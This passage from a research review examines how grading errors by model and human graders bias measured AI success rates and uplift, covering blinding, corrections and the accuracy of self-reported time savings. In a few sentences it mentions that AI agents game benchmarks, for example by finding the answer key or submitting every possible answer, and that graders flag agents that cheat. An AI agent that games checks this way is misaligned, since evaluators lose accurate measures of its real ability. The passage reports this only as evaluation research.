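On the two more detailed levels, a person agreed with a model at least as well as with another person, so by that standard a model could replace one of the human graders. But the standard is low for the fine categories, since the two people chose the same category for only 30% of the quotes. Gao and colleagues say that fine-grained uses of the labels need further validation.

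The models agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people. This could mean that they share mistakes, or that they apply 120 definitions more consistently than people can. As a rough test, suppose people choose the right category with probability *h* and models with probability *m*, and that wrong choices rarely coincide. Two people then agree about *h*² of the time, two models *m*², and a person and a model *hm*, which is the geometric mean of the other two. For the fine categories, agreement between a person and a model should then be about 0.43, but it was only 0.27 to 0.33. So the models probably share some tendencies that people don't, though the evidence is weak because the samples are small and cover different quotes.

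### How much of the work can a model take over?

The case for replacing some human grading with a model's is strongest when a behaviour leaves clear evidence in the transcript. Refusals are one example. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists others, such as an agent that finds the answer key or submits every possible answer, hoping one will match. Models can also notice faults that people miss, as they did for the annotators in Rosset and colleagues' study.

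Given the results from *Trace2Eval*, letting a model alone judge whether code is robust or an interface works well would be much riskier. Teams therefore have to decide label by label how to divide the grading between models and people. A team might accept a model's grades for refusals, have people confirm every report of cheating, and leave judgments of quality to experts.

To avoid human labelling, some teams have several models grade the same transcripts and go with the majority. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Dubois and colleagues warn that graders may favour longer outputs, and sometimes their own outputs or those of similar models. Three graders with the same bias would protect against it little better than one.

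Using models from different developers may help, but the evidence from Fan and colleagues is less clear than it seems. They report a kappa of 0.67 between two runs of one model and 0.37 between models from different families. If the 0.67 refers to the yes-or-no label, it must be a mistake, because the reported raw agreement of 77.8% limits kappa to about 0.58. The two runs agreed on 28 of 36 failures and the models from different families agreed on 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

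Summaries can also make graders seem more reliable than they are. Potts and Sudhof had two models judge whether 10,000 chatbot conversations contained a failure, and whether the failure was visible to the user. Kappa was 0.62 when the models read the conversations. It rose to 0.84 when they saw only a short report of signals, such as a frustrated user, that three models had already found. When they saw both the report and the conversation, kappa was 0.77.

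Potts and Sudhof chose the reports because they produced the highest agreement between graders. But some of that agreement arose because both graders read the same report and had helped produce the signals in it. If all three models had overlooked a false statement, neither grader could find it in the report. The graders may still have been more accurate with the reports, since a long conversation contains many distractions, but only a comparison with human labels could show this.

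*Transect* (2026) presents a partial solution, a tool built on Inspect Scout that summarizes what the agent did in a long transcript and links to the original passages. A reader can follow a link to check a doubtful statement. Omissions are harder to catch because nothing links to them, so evaluators should still compare some summaries with the complete transcripts.

Finally, a grader that works on one set of agents may fail on the next. The keyword search for refusals, for example, broke down when models used different words. A model grader is more flexible, but a new agent may behave in ways that the rubric doesn't cover, as when agents declared tasks unsolvable. Precision can also fall even if the grader is as good as before. If a new agent cheats a tenth as often as the old one, a much larger share of the flags will be false.

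More capable agents may also make mistakes that are harder for a model to recognise. Potts and Sudhof used models from 2026 to grade conversations from 2023 and 2024. They acknowledge that their success may depend partly on this gap in ability, an advantage that evaluators of the newest agents don't have.

*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* used the same grader for every agent, so a change of grader couldn't be mistaken for a change in the agents. But the grader may still be more accurate for some agents than for others. Dubois and colleagues recommend validating the whole setup again whenever the grading model changes. Evaluators should also revalidate it for each new agent, using a fresh sample of human labels that includes some unflagged transcripts. They should report the errors for each agent separately, because an average could hide poor grading of the new agent.

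## How does grading error change a success rate or a measured uplift?

For a pass-or-fail grader, sensitivity (Se) is another name for recall, the share of true successes that it passes, and specificity (Sp) is the share of true failures that it fails. If the true success rate is *p*, correct passes make up *p*·Se of all attempts, and undeserved passes make up (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp). The success rate that the study reports is therefore

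graded rate = *p*·Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp).

In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, the tests passed 540 of the 580 true successes and failed 360 of the 420 true failures, so Se was 93% and Sp was 86%. The graded rate of 60% was close to the true rate of 58% because the 40 true successes that the tests failed offset 40 of the 60 true failures that they passed.

Undeserved passes and undeserved fails don't usually cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its graded rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. In general, the errors cancel when the true rate is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), where Se is the share of right answers the grader passes and Sp is the share of wrong answers it fails. Below that rate, there are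 enough wrong answers for undeserved passes to outnumber undeserved fails, so an imperfect grader tends to overstate the success rates of weak systems and understate those of strong ones.

### Equal errors shrink an uplift

The formula can be rearranged as (1 − Sp) + *p*(Se + Sp − 1). If graders are equally accurate in both arms of an uplift study, the term (1 − Sp) is the same in each and disappears when the researchers subtract one rate from the other. This leaves

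measured uplift = true uplift × (Se + Sp − 1).

Suppose 30% of people succeed with AI and 20% without it, and graders have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The graded success rates are 0.27 + 0.035 = 30.5% with AI and 0.18 + 0.04 = 22% without it. Grading error multiplies the true uplift by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.85 here, so an uplift of 10 percentage points is measured as 8.5. The study would need over 40% more participants to detect the smaller difference as reliably.

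Grading error can distort ratios more than differences. If AI doubled the success rate from 3% to 6%, these graders would report an increase of only about a third, from about 7.6% to 10.1%. But if error rates are the same with and without AI, and Se + Sp is greater than 1, grading error can't reverse the direction of an uplift, and on average it doesn't create one where none exists.

### Unequal errors can create one

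Now suppose AI makes no difference and 20% of people succeed in both arms. Graders are as accurate as before in the arm without AI, but AI-assisted failures look more convincing, so specificity in the AI arm is 0.90. The graded success rate is 0.18 + 0.08 = 26% with AI, compared with 22% without. The study reports an uplift of 4 percentage points when the true uplift is zero.

This is differential error, and it can also exaggerate a real uplift or hide part of one. In the table, graders always have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 in the arm without AI.

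| Grading in the AI arm | True rates, with and without AI | Graded rates | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as without AI | 30%, 20% | 30.5%, 22% | 8.5 points |
| Lenient (Sp 0.90) | 20%, 20% | 26%, 22% | 4 points |
| Lenient (Sp 0.90) | 30%, 20% | 34%, 22% | 12 points |
| Suspicious (Se 0.80) | 30%, 20% | 27.5%, 22% | 5.5 points |

A larger study doesn't remove the false uplift of 4 points, and makes it more likely to be statistically significant. With 75 people in each arm, it usually wouldn't be significant, but with 1,000 in each arm, it would be a little more than half the time.

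Some evidence suggests that graders treat AI-written work differently. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compares feedback written by teaching assistants with feedback written by a language model. The model scored the assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and its own feedback higher. A grader like this would exaggerate the benefit of AI in an uplift study. However, the human raters may also have been biased, so the comparison doesn't show whose scores were right.

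Style alone can also change a grade. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two model graders gave lower marks to essays with informal language or non-native phrasing. Style hardly affected their marks for mathematics, but they gave nearly all those answers close to full marks, which left little room for an effect to show. People who write with AI are likely to use less informal language and non-native phrasing, so a study with such a grader could measure an uplift even if the arguments were no better.

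Knowing that someone used AI can instead lower a grader's ratings. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used none. Ratings did not change significantly when the statement described help with writing, coding or research, which is closer to what participants in most uplift studies receive. Leysen and colleagues know of no similar experiment with human reviewers of papers, but they cite one on news articles, in which disclosing help from AI tools slightly lowered ratings from both human readers and models.

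### How graders can tell who used AI

Removing the participant's name and study arm from a file may not blind a grader, because the work itself contains clues about whether AI was used. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), annotators judged whether people or AI had written a set of English articles. Those who rarely used language models did badly and were overconfident, while five who often used them for writing were accurate. Expert graders who use AI in their own work may therefore be the hardest to blind.

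Code contains clues about whether a person or an AI wrote it. *AICD Bench* (2026) lists tutorial-like comments and redundant checks as signs of AI, and quick fixes and commented-out experiments as signs of a human programmer. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob (2026) trained a program on simple features of style and layout, using a dataset of 600,000 samples. Given one human and one AI sample, the program would rate the AI sample as more likely to be AI-written about 99.5% of the time. A human grader would probably do worse, especially with code that a person and an AI wrote together.

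A grader can infer a participant's study arm from logs even without seeing the AI conversation. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) saved each participant's draft answers every minute. Among people with access to an assistant, the largest jump between two saved versions was typically 198 words for those who used it and 28 for those who didn't. A grader who saw the saved versions could easily spot pasted text.

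Evaluators can give graders only the finished work, remove leftover chat, and put all the answers or code into the same format. Removing comments from code may go too far, because graders may need to assess them. Mixing work from the different arms makes it harder to guess which arm each piece came from, and keeps a drift in grading standards from looking like an effect of AI.

The best evidence on how much blinding matters comes from medicine. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. The unblinded assessors made treatments look better, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.92). In an uplift study where 20% of people succeed in both arms, a bias of that size would raise the graded success rate in the AI arm to about 22.5%.

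The effect probably depends on how much judgment the grade requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, another review of medical research, gives a ratio of 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes, which would turn the same 20% into 28%. That figure comes from a single study and is imprecise (0.43 to 0.96). When the review pooled studies that had analysed objective and subjective outcomes together, the ratio was 1.01, or almost no bias. The direction of the bias may also differ in AI research, because medical assessors often hope that a treatment works, whereas graders of AI-assisted work may be either impressed by AI or suspicious of it.

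Participants in an uplift study know whether they are using a chatbot, even when the graders do not. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had worked on uplift studies. The experts regarded blinded assessors and analysts as only a partial remedy, because participants' expectations of AI can change how they perform. Even perfect grading would not remove that effect from the measured uplift.

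### Blinded grading in a biology trial

In a trial by Hong and colleagues, the main outcome was whether novices physically completed three core laboratory tasks that together modelled a virology workflow. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 participants worked in a laboratory with access to language models and the internet, and 76 worked with the internet alone.

Participants submitted their samples under secret ID codes. Two couriers collected the samples. They knew the arm assignments but had no part in designing the study, assessing the outcomes or analysing the data. The team mixed samples from both arms and assessed them in batches, so that the time of submission would not reveal the arm. Staff who did not know the arm assignments measured the samples with laboratory instruments and compared the readings with numerical thresholds. For some results, participants submitted their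 own data and staff checked it.

Blinding also protected decisions about the rules from bias. After the study ended but before unblinding, the team lowered one success threshold because the limited materials it had supplied made the original unrealistic. The staff could not yet tell which arm the change would benefit. An independent committee of three, also blinded, decided which participants had taken part fully enough for a secondary analysis, but it did not grade the laboratory work.

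Four of the 77 people with language models completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059).

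Accurate grading matters a great deal when success is this rare. If graders had wrongly passed 5% of the people who did not complete the workflow, they would have added about seven false completions to the nine real ones. Grading with instruments makes such errors less likely, and graders can't use writing style to guess who used AI when they are assessing a sample of cells.

Written answers are harder to protect from grader bias. Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem, with or without an AI assistant, and had GPT-5-mini grade each reply ten times. Two economics students then graded a random sample of 117 replies by hand. The students didn't know that some participants had used an assistant, and the team told them not to mark down answers that seemed good enough to be AI-written. The correlation between the model's scores and the students' average was 0.95.

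That high correlation doesn't rule out differential error. If the model gave every AI-assisted answer an extra half point out of ten, the correlation would hardly change, but the measured uplift would rise by half a point. Comparing the model's scores with the students' separately in each arm is a more useful check. Cruces and colleagues also tried other model graders, and the estimated benefit of AI was somewhat larger with Claude Haiku 4.5 and somewhat smaller with Gemini Flash 3.0. The study's main finding, that AI helped less-educated people more, barely changed. We would expect this if each grader favoured or penalised AI-assisted work about equally in both education groups, since that error cancels when the researchers compare the groups.

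### Correcting for known errors

If researchers know Se and Sp, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

corrected rate = (graded rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Lee and colleagues credit this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example with a real uplift, it turns 30.5% back into 0.255 / 0.85 = 30%, and 22% into 0.17 / 0.85 = 20%. METR's adjustment for strict maintainers, dividing by 68%, is the same correction with Se = 0.68 and Sp = 1, which assumes that maintainers never accept a patch they should have rejected.

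The correction magnifies random error because it divides by Se + Sp − 1, which is less than 1. If the 30.5% comes from 300 attempts, its margin of error is about ±5.2 percentage points, and the corrected 30% has a margin of about ±6.1. If Se + Sp − 1 were 0.2, the corrected margin would be five times as wide as the original. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method requires Se + Sp − 1 to differ from zero. At zero, the grader passes successes and failures equally often, so the grades contain no information about the true rate.

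Correcting for equal errors raises the uplift from 8.5 points to 10, but it also increases the margin of error by the same factor, so the evidence that AI helped is no stronger.

Researchers can estimate Se and Sp by having a more reliable grader, such as an expert with extra time, independently regrade a random sample of attempts from each arm, then counting how often the original grades match that grader's passes (Se) and fails (Sp). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this method to check how well GPT-5.4 could tell whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. The model correctly labelled 61 of 70 similar pairs (Se 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (Sp 0.968). If it labelled 10% of a larger set similar, the corrected figure would be about 8%.

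These estimates have errors of their own. The approximate variance of the corrected rate, as Lee and colleagues give it, is

[*g*(1 − *g*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *p*²·Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where *g* is the graded rate, *n* is the number of attempts it is based on, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of true failures and true successes in the double-graded sample. If the researchers double-grade another 100 attempts, 30 of them successes, the margin for the corrected 30% grows from ±6.1 to ±8.3 points. If they do the same separately for the arm without AI, the uplift becomes 10 points with a margin of about ±11, so they can no longer rule out zero. Grading more attempts once doesn't remove this uncertainty. For the lenient grader that Lee and colleagues describe, an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 double-graded examples when the graded rate is 30%,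 even with unlimited other data.

Using one pair of error rates for both arms saves work but can enlarge a false uplift. In the example of the false uplift, applying the error rates from the arm without AI to both arms would correct 26% to 24.7% and 22% to 20%, so the false uplift would grow from 4 points to 4.7.

Fiedler (2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*) found a much worse case when comparing two language models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but in the model grader's raw grades it scored 12.7 points lower. The grader was much less reliable on Gemma's answers, with Se + Sp − 1 at 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Applying one shared correction to both models increased the false deficit to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Correcting each model separately gave a difference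 close to zero, but with an interval from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts from the trusted grades for a small sample and gives the model grader less weight when it is unreliable. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each of the things compared, and making weaker claims when the grader is poor or the error rates differ.

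### When there is no trustworthy reference

All of these corrections treat the second set of grades as the truth, so they move the result towards the expert's opinion whether or not that opinion is more accurate. Suppose an ordinary grader makes no mistakes and correctly reports a success rate of 20%, while the expert misjudges 10% of successes and 10% of failures. The expert then passes 26% of attempts. Compared with the expert's grades, the ordinary grader seems to have a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.97, and the formula changes the accurate 20% to 26%.

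Mistakes that graders share are harder to notice. If both graders accept fluent but wrong answers, double-grading will show few errors in the AI arm, and the correction will not remove the false uplift.

Agreement between two ordinary graders can't replace a reference. Their pass-or-fail grades give four counts, only three of which are independent once the total is fixed, but there are five unknowns: the true success rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Many combinations of these values fit the same counts, so researchers would need further assumptions, such as independent errors, to choose between them.

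Evaluators can calculate how much grading error would have to differ between arms to explain their result. If the true success rate were 20% in both arms, and graders passed the same share of true successes in each, a measured uplift of 4 percentage points would require graders to pass an extra 5% of the failures in the AI arm, which is quite plausible. An uplift of 20 points would require an extra 25%, which is much harder to believe if the graders were blinded and had clear criteria.

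## How accurate are people's own reports of time and speed-up?

Studies of speed need times as well as grades, and participants often report the times themselves. People can report on their own speed in four ways, and they may be more accurate in some than in others. Suppose a developer in a study agrees to fix the invoice program.

| Kind of report | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "This will take 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it." | Recorded time, but only for the condition in which the developer ends up working |
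| Self-reported time | "This took me 50 minutes." | Recorded time for the same task |
| Retrospective judgment of speed-up | "AI cut my time by a fifth over the whole study." | The effect measured in a randomized trial |
| Counterfactual estimate | "This task would have taken me 70 minutes without AI." | Average times of similar people in the other condition |

A developer only has to remember one piece of work to report a time, but to judge a speed-up they have to compare tasks of different difficulty, or compare a task with a version of it that never happened. Nobody can check the second kind of comparison for a single task, because a developer who has already fixed the program would know the solution when repeating it.

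### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

Becker and colleagues' trial at METR is the best evidence on these questions, because it collected forecasts, reported times and judgments of speed-up from the same people. The trial ran from February to June 2025, and its 16 developers had been contributing to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task. If they had chosen before the tasks were listed, a developer who knew AI would be available might have defined a bigger task.

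Developers were allowed to use AI on 136 of the 246 tasks and not on the other 110. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers were asked to report only the time they spent actively working, so 2.5 hours of work spread over a week counted as 2.5 hours. They gave one figure for the work up to the first review and another for any changes after it. The sum of the two was the trial's main outcome.

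The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the regression

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + error,

where *T* is the reported time, AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. Including the forecast corrects for differences in difficulty that arise by chance. The tasks that allowed AI happened to be a little harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the others. A simple ratio of average times would have shown a 34% slowdown, but the regression gave 19%. METR (2026) gives the confidence interval as +2% to +39%.

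The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their times by 24%. After the study, the researchers asked them how much AI had changed the time their tasks took, on a scale where 2 meant twice as fast, 1 meant no difference, and 0.5 meant half as fast. On average, their answers implied that AI had cut their times by 20%. So even after an average of eight or nine tasks each with AI allowed, they still believed that AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down.

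The developers believed tasks took 20% less time with AI, but the measured time was 19% more, a gap of 39 percentage points. Relative to work without AI, tasks with AI took about 1.5 times as long as the developers believed (1.19 / 0.80 = 1.49). Even if the true slowdown was 2%, the bottom of the interval, the gap would be 22 points.

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools, used by experts on code they knew well. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how current tools affect speed, but it is still useful evidence about how well people judge the effect of a tool they have just used.

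The same developers were much better at other kinds of forecast. They had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, with a correlation between forecast and reported times of 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for those without it. They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on tasks for which they had forecast a saving of at least a third. They were wrong about the average effect of AI, but the regression doesn't depend on their optimism because it uses their forecasts only as a measure of difficulty.

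### Can the reported times be trusted?

The 19% slowdown, which showed that developers had misjudged their speed, is itself based on times they reported. They reported the time for each task separately, and the researchers compared the times with and without AI. An error of the same percentage in both conditions would cancel out. The developers were paid $150 an hour, which gave them a reason to round up, but the same reason in both conditions.

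For reporting errors to account for the whole 19% slowdown, developers would have had to overstate their times with AI by 19% relative to their times without it. If their belief in AI had affected their reports, it would probably have led them to understate their times with AI, and the true slowdown would be larger than 19%. They might still have overstated those times, for example by counting time spent on social media while the AI was working.

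Becker and colleagues checked this using the developers' screen recordings. The total length of the recordings for each task gave a 25% slowdown, and the reported times for the same tasks gave 24%. In this subset, reporting errors differed between the two conditions by only about 1% on average (1.25 / 1.24 = 1.01). The check doesn't show that individual reports were accurate, but reporting errors would bias the slowdown estimate only if they differed between conditions.

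The recordings are only partly independent of the reports, because the developers made both. A developer who forgot to record part of a task could also have forgotten to report it, and one who checked the recording's length before reporting a time would have made the two agree. The unrecorded changes after a review matter less, since work after review averaged only 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without. Recordings can also include breaks that developers were supposed to leave out of their reports.

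A more serious concern is that the check may have excluded the tasks with the worst reporting errors. For its activity analysis, the team dropped recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, and it may have applied the same filter here. The paper describes the filter only for results based on the labelled recordings, and the check uses only the recordings' length, not the labels, which suggests that the filter did not apply. But the paper doesn't state this or give the number of tasks in the check.

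The check could have failed even with the filter. Suppose two recordings, one with AI and one without, each last 60 minutes. Reports of 72 minutes with AI and 48 without would both be within 20% of the recorded time, but they would imply that AI slowed the work by 50%, though the recordings show no slowdown. A close match between reported and recorded speed-up would therefore be some evidence that errors were similar in the two conditions, but only for tasks with fairly accurate reports.

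Outsiders can't easily settle the question. The copy of the trial's public data described in *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) contains forecasts and reported times but no recording lengths. The number of recordings that the 20% filter removed from the activity analysis would also help, but the paper doesn't separate these from recordings dropped for other reasons.

The reported times were probably good enough to compare the two conditions, though not to rule out a small bias. If developers overstated their AI times by 2% relative to their times without AI, correcting for it would bring the lower end of the confidence interval to zero. Such an error would hardly affect the much larger gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured. Reported times may be less reliable with newer tools, since some developers in METR's later trial struggled to report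 time on a task when they did unrelated work while an agent ran.

### Forecasts for simple tasks

People also overestimate AI's benefits on tasks that take only a minute or two. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used 24 simple tasks, such as naming an Olympic medalist or summarising an article. They asked 401 people to predict how long the tasks would take. Another 836 people did them, either alone or with GPT-4o in a chat window, while a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

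On average, people expected AI to save 68.5 seconds per task, but actual times with and without AI did not differ significantly overall. Predictions for working alone were off by only 2.5 seconds on average, while tasks done with AI took 57.8 seconds longer than predicted. Yu and colleagues call this the speedup illusion.

The predictions for working alone were less accurate than that average suggests. People underestimated the time they would need to process information by 29 seconds and overestimated the time they would need to create or edit content by 24 seconds, so these errors largely cancelled out in the average. But the errors in predictions for working with AI were larger and in the same direction for all four categories of task.

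AI did help with the harder versions of the tasks, saving 26 seconds on average. The worst prediction was for a logic problem. People expected AI to save more than two minutes on it, but those who used AI took almost two minutes longer than those who worked alone, largely because GPT-4o tended to give long, hard-to-follow answers.

The experiment compares people's forecasts with other people's times, because doing a task first would have influenced the forecast, and forecasting first might have changed how people did the task. It can therefore show that people are too optimistic on average, but not whether a given person misjudged their own speed. Some forecasters may also have imagined a better AI tool than GPT-4o. Participants didn't estimate afterwards how much time AI had saved them, so the study supports only the first half of METR's finding, that people overestimate beforehand how much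 time AI will save them.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a similar result. Participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. Nearly all of the error came from underestimating how long the tasks would take with AI. Participants expected 43.3 seconds, and the tasks took 86.2.

### Guessing how long it would have taken otherwise

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on computer-based problems for up to 13 hours, with or without access to language models. They ran a timer that they were supposed to pause during breaks, and also estimated how long the task would have taken them in the other condition. The paper charts these estimates beside the measured times for each benchmark, but doesn't give a figure for the difference between them.

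Researchers could in principle check the estimates by comparing groups. If people who used a language model guess that a task would have taken them four hours without it, and people who had none take three, the first group has probably overestimated the time saved. In this study, the comparison is hard to interpret because participants stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint, so the measured times partly reflect when people gave up. Novices were right about 5% of the time without language models and about 17% of the time with them, so most of the times are for wrong answers. A participant who guessed "six hours without a language model" might have meant six hours to reach a correct answer or six hours before giving up.

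Participants were also poor judges of whether they had succeeded. When they said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was about 45% with language models and 35% without. People who don't realize their answer is wrong will also struggle to estimate how long a correct one would have taken.

Participants also differed in how much experience they could base their estimates on. The ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between conditions from task to task, so they had tried both. Most of the 47 with a scientific background did a single task in one condition and had to imagine the other. Averages that combine the two groups could hide a large difference in accuracy, so researchers should report each group's results separately.

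### What workers said in 2026

Many surveys rely entirely on people's own estimates. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about the effect of AI on their work. The median respondent reported a 3x change in speed. The median reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how the question was worded.

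Even an accurate report of speed-up can overstate the gain in value. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a website in 4 hours of a 40-hour week, when making it without AI would have taken 30 times as long. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, or 3.9 times as long. But the academic would probably never have spent 120 hours on a website, so the week's work was not 3.9 times as valuable. People who start doing more of the tasks that AI speeds up can truthfully report a large speed-up while producing little extra value.

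To measure value, METR asked three questions that should have had consistent answers. The first asked how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and the second asked how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have had to hire. The third asked about the fraction of the value. Its answer was meant to be roughly the reciprocal of the number of months, but the two differed noticeably. The answers were still broadly consistent, and METR removed only 10 of the 359 original responses for quality problems. However, consistent answers can still be inaccurate, because someone who mistakenly believes that AI doubles their output will also answer consistently.

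METR has other reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. It examined seven people who had given a value of 10x or more on at least two questions. Two of them had public results that METR could check, and it is confident that both had overstated the change. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have made them too pessimistic. They may also do different work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

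The survey had no measured times or output to check the answers against. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that has compared self-reported and measured gains for the same people on the same measure. The evidence that people misjudge their speed-up after using AI for real work therefore comes mainly from that trial's 16 developers. Subtracting 39 points from every survey result on that basis would be a mistake, particularly when the survey asks about value and covers newer tools.

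A survey's wording can also hide slowdowns. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, notes that positively framed questions may record bad outcomes only as disagreement. If a survey asks whether people agree that AI makes them faster, those who saw no change and those who became slower will both disagree. METR's exit question in the 2025 trial avoided this by allowing answers below 1, which indicated a slowdown, so its wording can't explain why the developers didn't notice theirs.

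### Why do people misjudge the effect of AI?

Researchers have suggested several causes, which could all operate together. Yu and colleagues think people mistake less effort for less time. In their experiment, people who used AI rated the tasks an average of 0.61 points less demanding on a seven-point scale, even though they were no faster overall. Pasting the instructions straight into the chat window lowered the effort rating further without saving a significant amount of time. Some developers in METR's trial also said work with AI felt easier, though others noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something other than speed.

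These results show that effort can fall when time doesn't, but not that lower effort causes the misjudgment. To test that, researchers would have to change how hard a task feels while keeping its length the same. The people who made the forecasts had not done the tasks, so any effect of effort on their predictions must have come from earlier experience with AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of how engineers use coding agents, provides some evidence against the explanation. The hours people said they had saved were almost unrelated to whether AI had made their work more or less mentally demanding (a correlation of 0.11). If people judged time by effort, those who found the work easier should have reported clearly larger savings. But the study compares different people doing different work, so it can't rule out that effort affects how one person judges a single task.

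Another possible explanation is that people don't count the time they spend waiting for AI, but that time seems too short to account for the errors in METR's trial or in the speedup experiment by Yu and colleagues. In METR's valid labelled recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output. If they had ignored both, tasks with AI would have seemed about 4% longer than tasks without it (1.19 × 0.87 = 1.04), rather than 20% shorter. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 seconds to respond, while the prediction error was nearly a minute. Most of the extra time must have gone into writing prompts and reading the answers, which people may also have overlooked. Waiting could matter more with agents that run for many minutes.

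Memory could distort judgments too. METR held its exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, and developers had to sum up all their AI-assisted work in one number. They might have remembered an impressive piece of generated code better than the hour they spent trying to fix another. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by asking for the same judgment immediately after each task and again a month later. But memory can't fully explain the error, because the developers made much the same mistake in their forecasts, before they had anything to remember.

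That suggests people may start out believing that AI saves time and fall back on that belief when asked what happened. The developers' average estimate of the time saved fell only from 24% before the trial to 20% after it. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and they expected even larger reductions, of 39% and 38% respectively. Yu and colleagues' participants were not equally optimistic about every kind of help. They expected a highly intelligent human helper to save them only 17 seconds, much less than they expected from AI.

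Using AI doesn't necessarily correct the belief. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, people who had already completed a task with AI were less likely to agree that later tasks were faster to do alone. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing how the belief forms, but it tests the effect of using AI, not of expecting it to help. METR's trial could help test the effect of expectation, since each of the 16 developers gave both forecasts and a final judgment. If those who expected the most from AI also reported the largest savings, regardless of their measured times, expectation would be a more convincing explanation. But Becker and colleagues report only the average forecast and the average final judgment, which can be similar even if many individuals changed their minds.

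## How do adjustments to reported times bias measured uplift?

Researchers can adjust the times that participants report, for example by replacing some with recorded times or leaving out doubtful ones. This may make individual times more accurate and still make the measured effect of AI less accurate. To see how, let *b* be the reported time divided by the true time. Someone who works for 60 minutes and writes down 48 has a *b* of 0.8. If *b* is the same for everyone within an arm, then

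reported ratio = true ratio × *b*(AI) / *b*(no AI),

where each ratio is the average time with AI divided by the average time without it.

If everyone reports 80% of the true time, the two values of *b* cancel and the ratio between the arms is still correct. But if tasks take 60 minutes in both arms, and people with AI report 51 minutes while the others report accurately, the study will find a 15% time saving when there was none. In a regression on the logarithm of time, such as the one Becker and colleagues used for METR's first trial with developers, the bias is log *b*(AI) − log *b*(no AI), and a larger sample does not reduce it. Random errors in individual reports widen the margin of error but don't shift the estimate, provided they average out to the same *b* in both arms.

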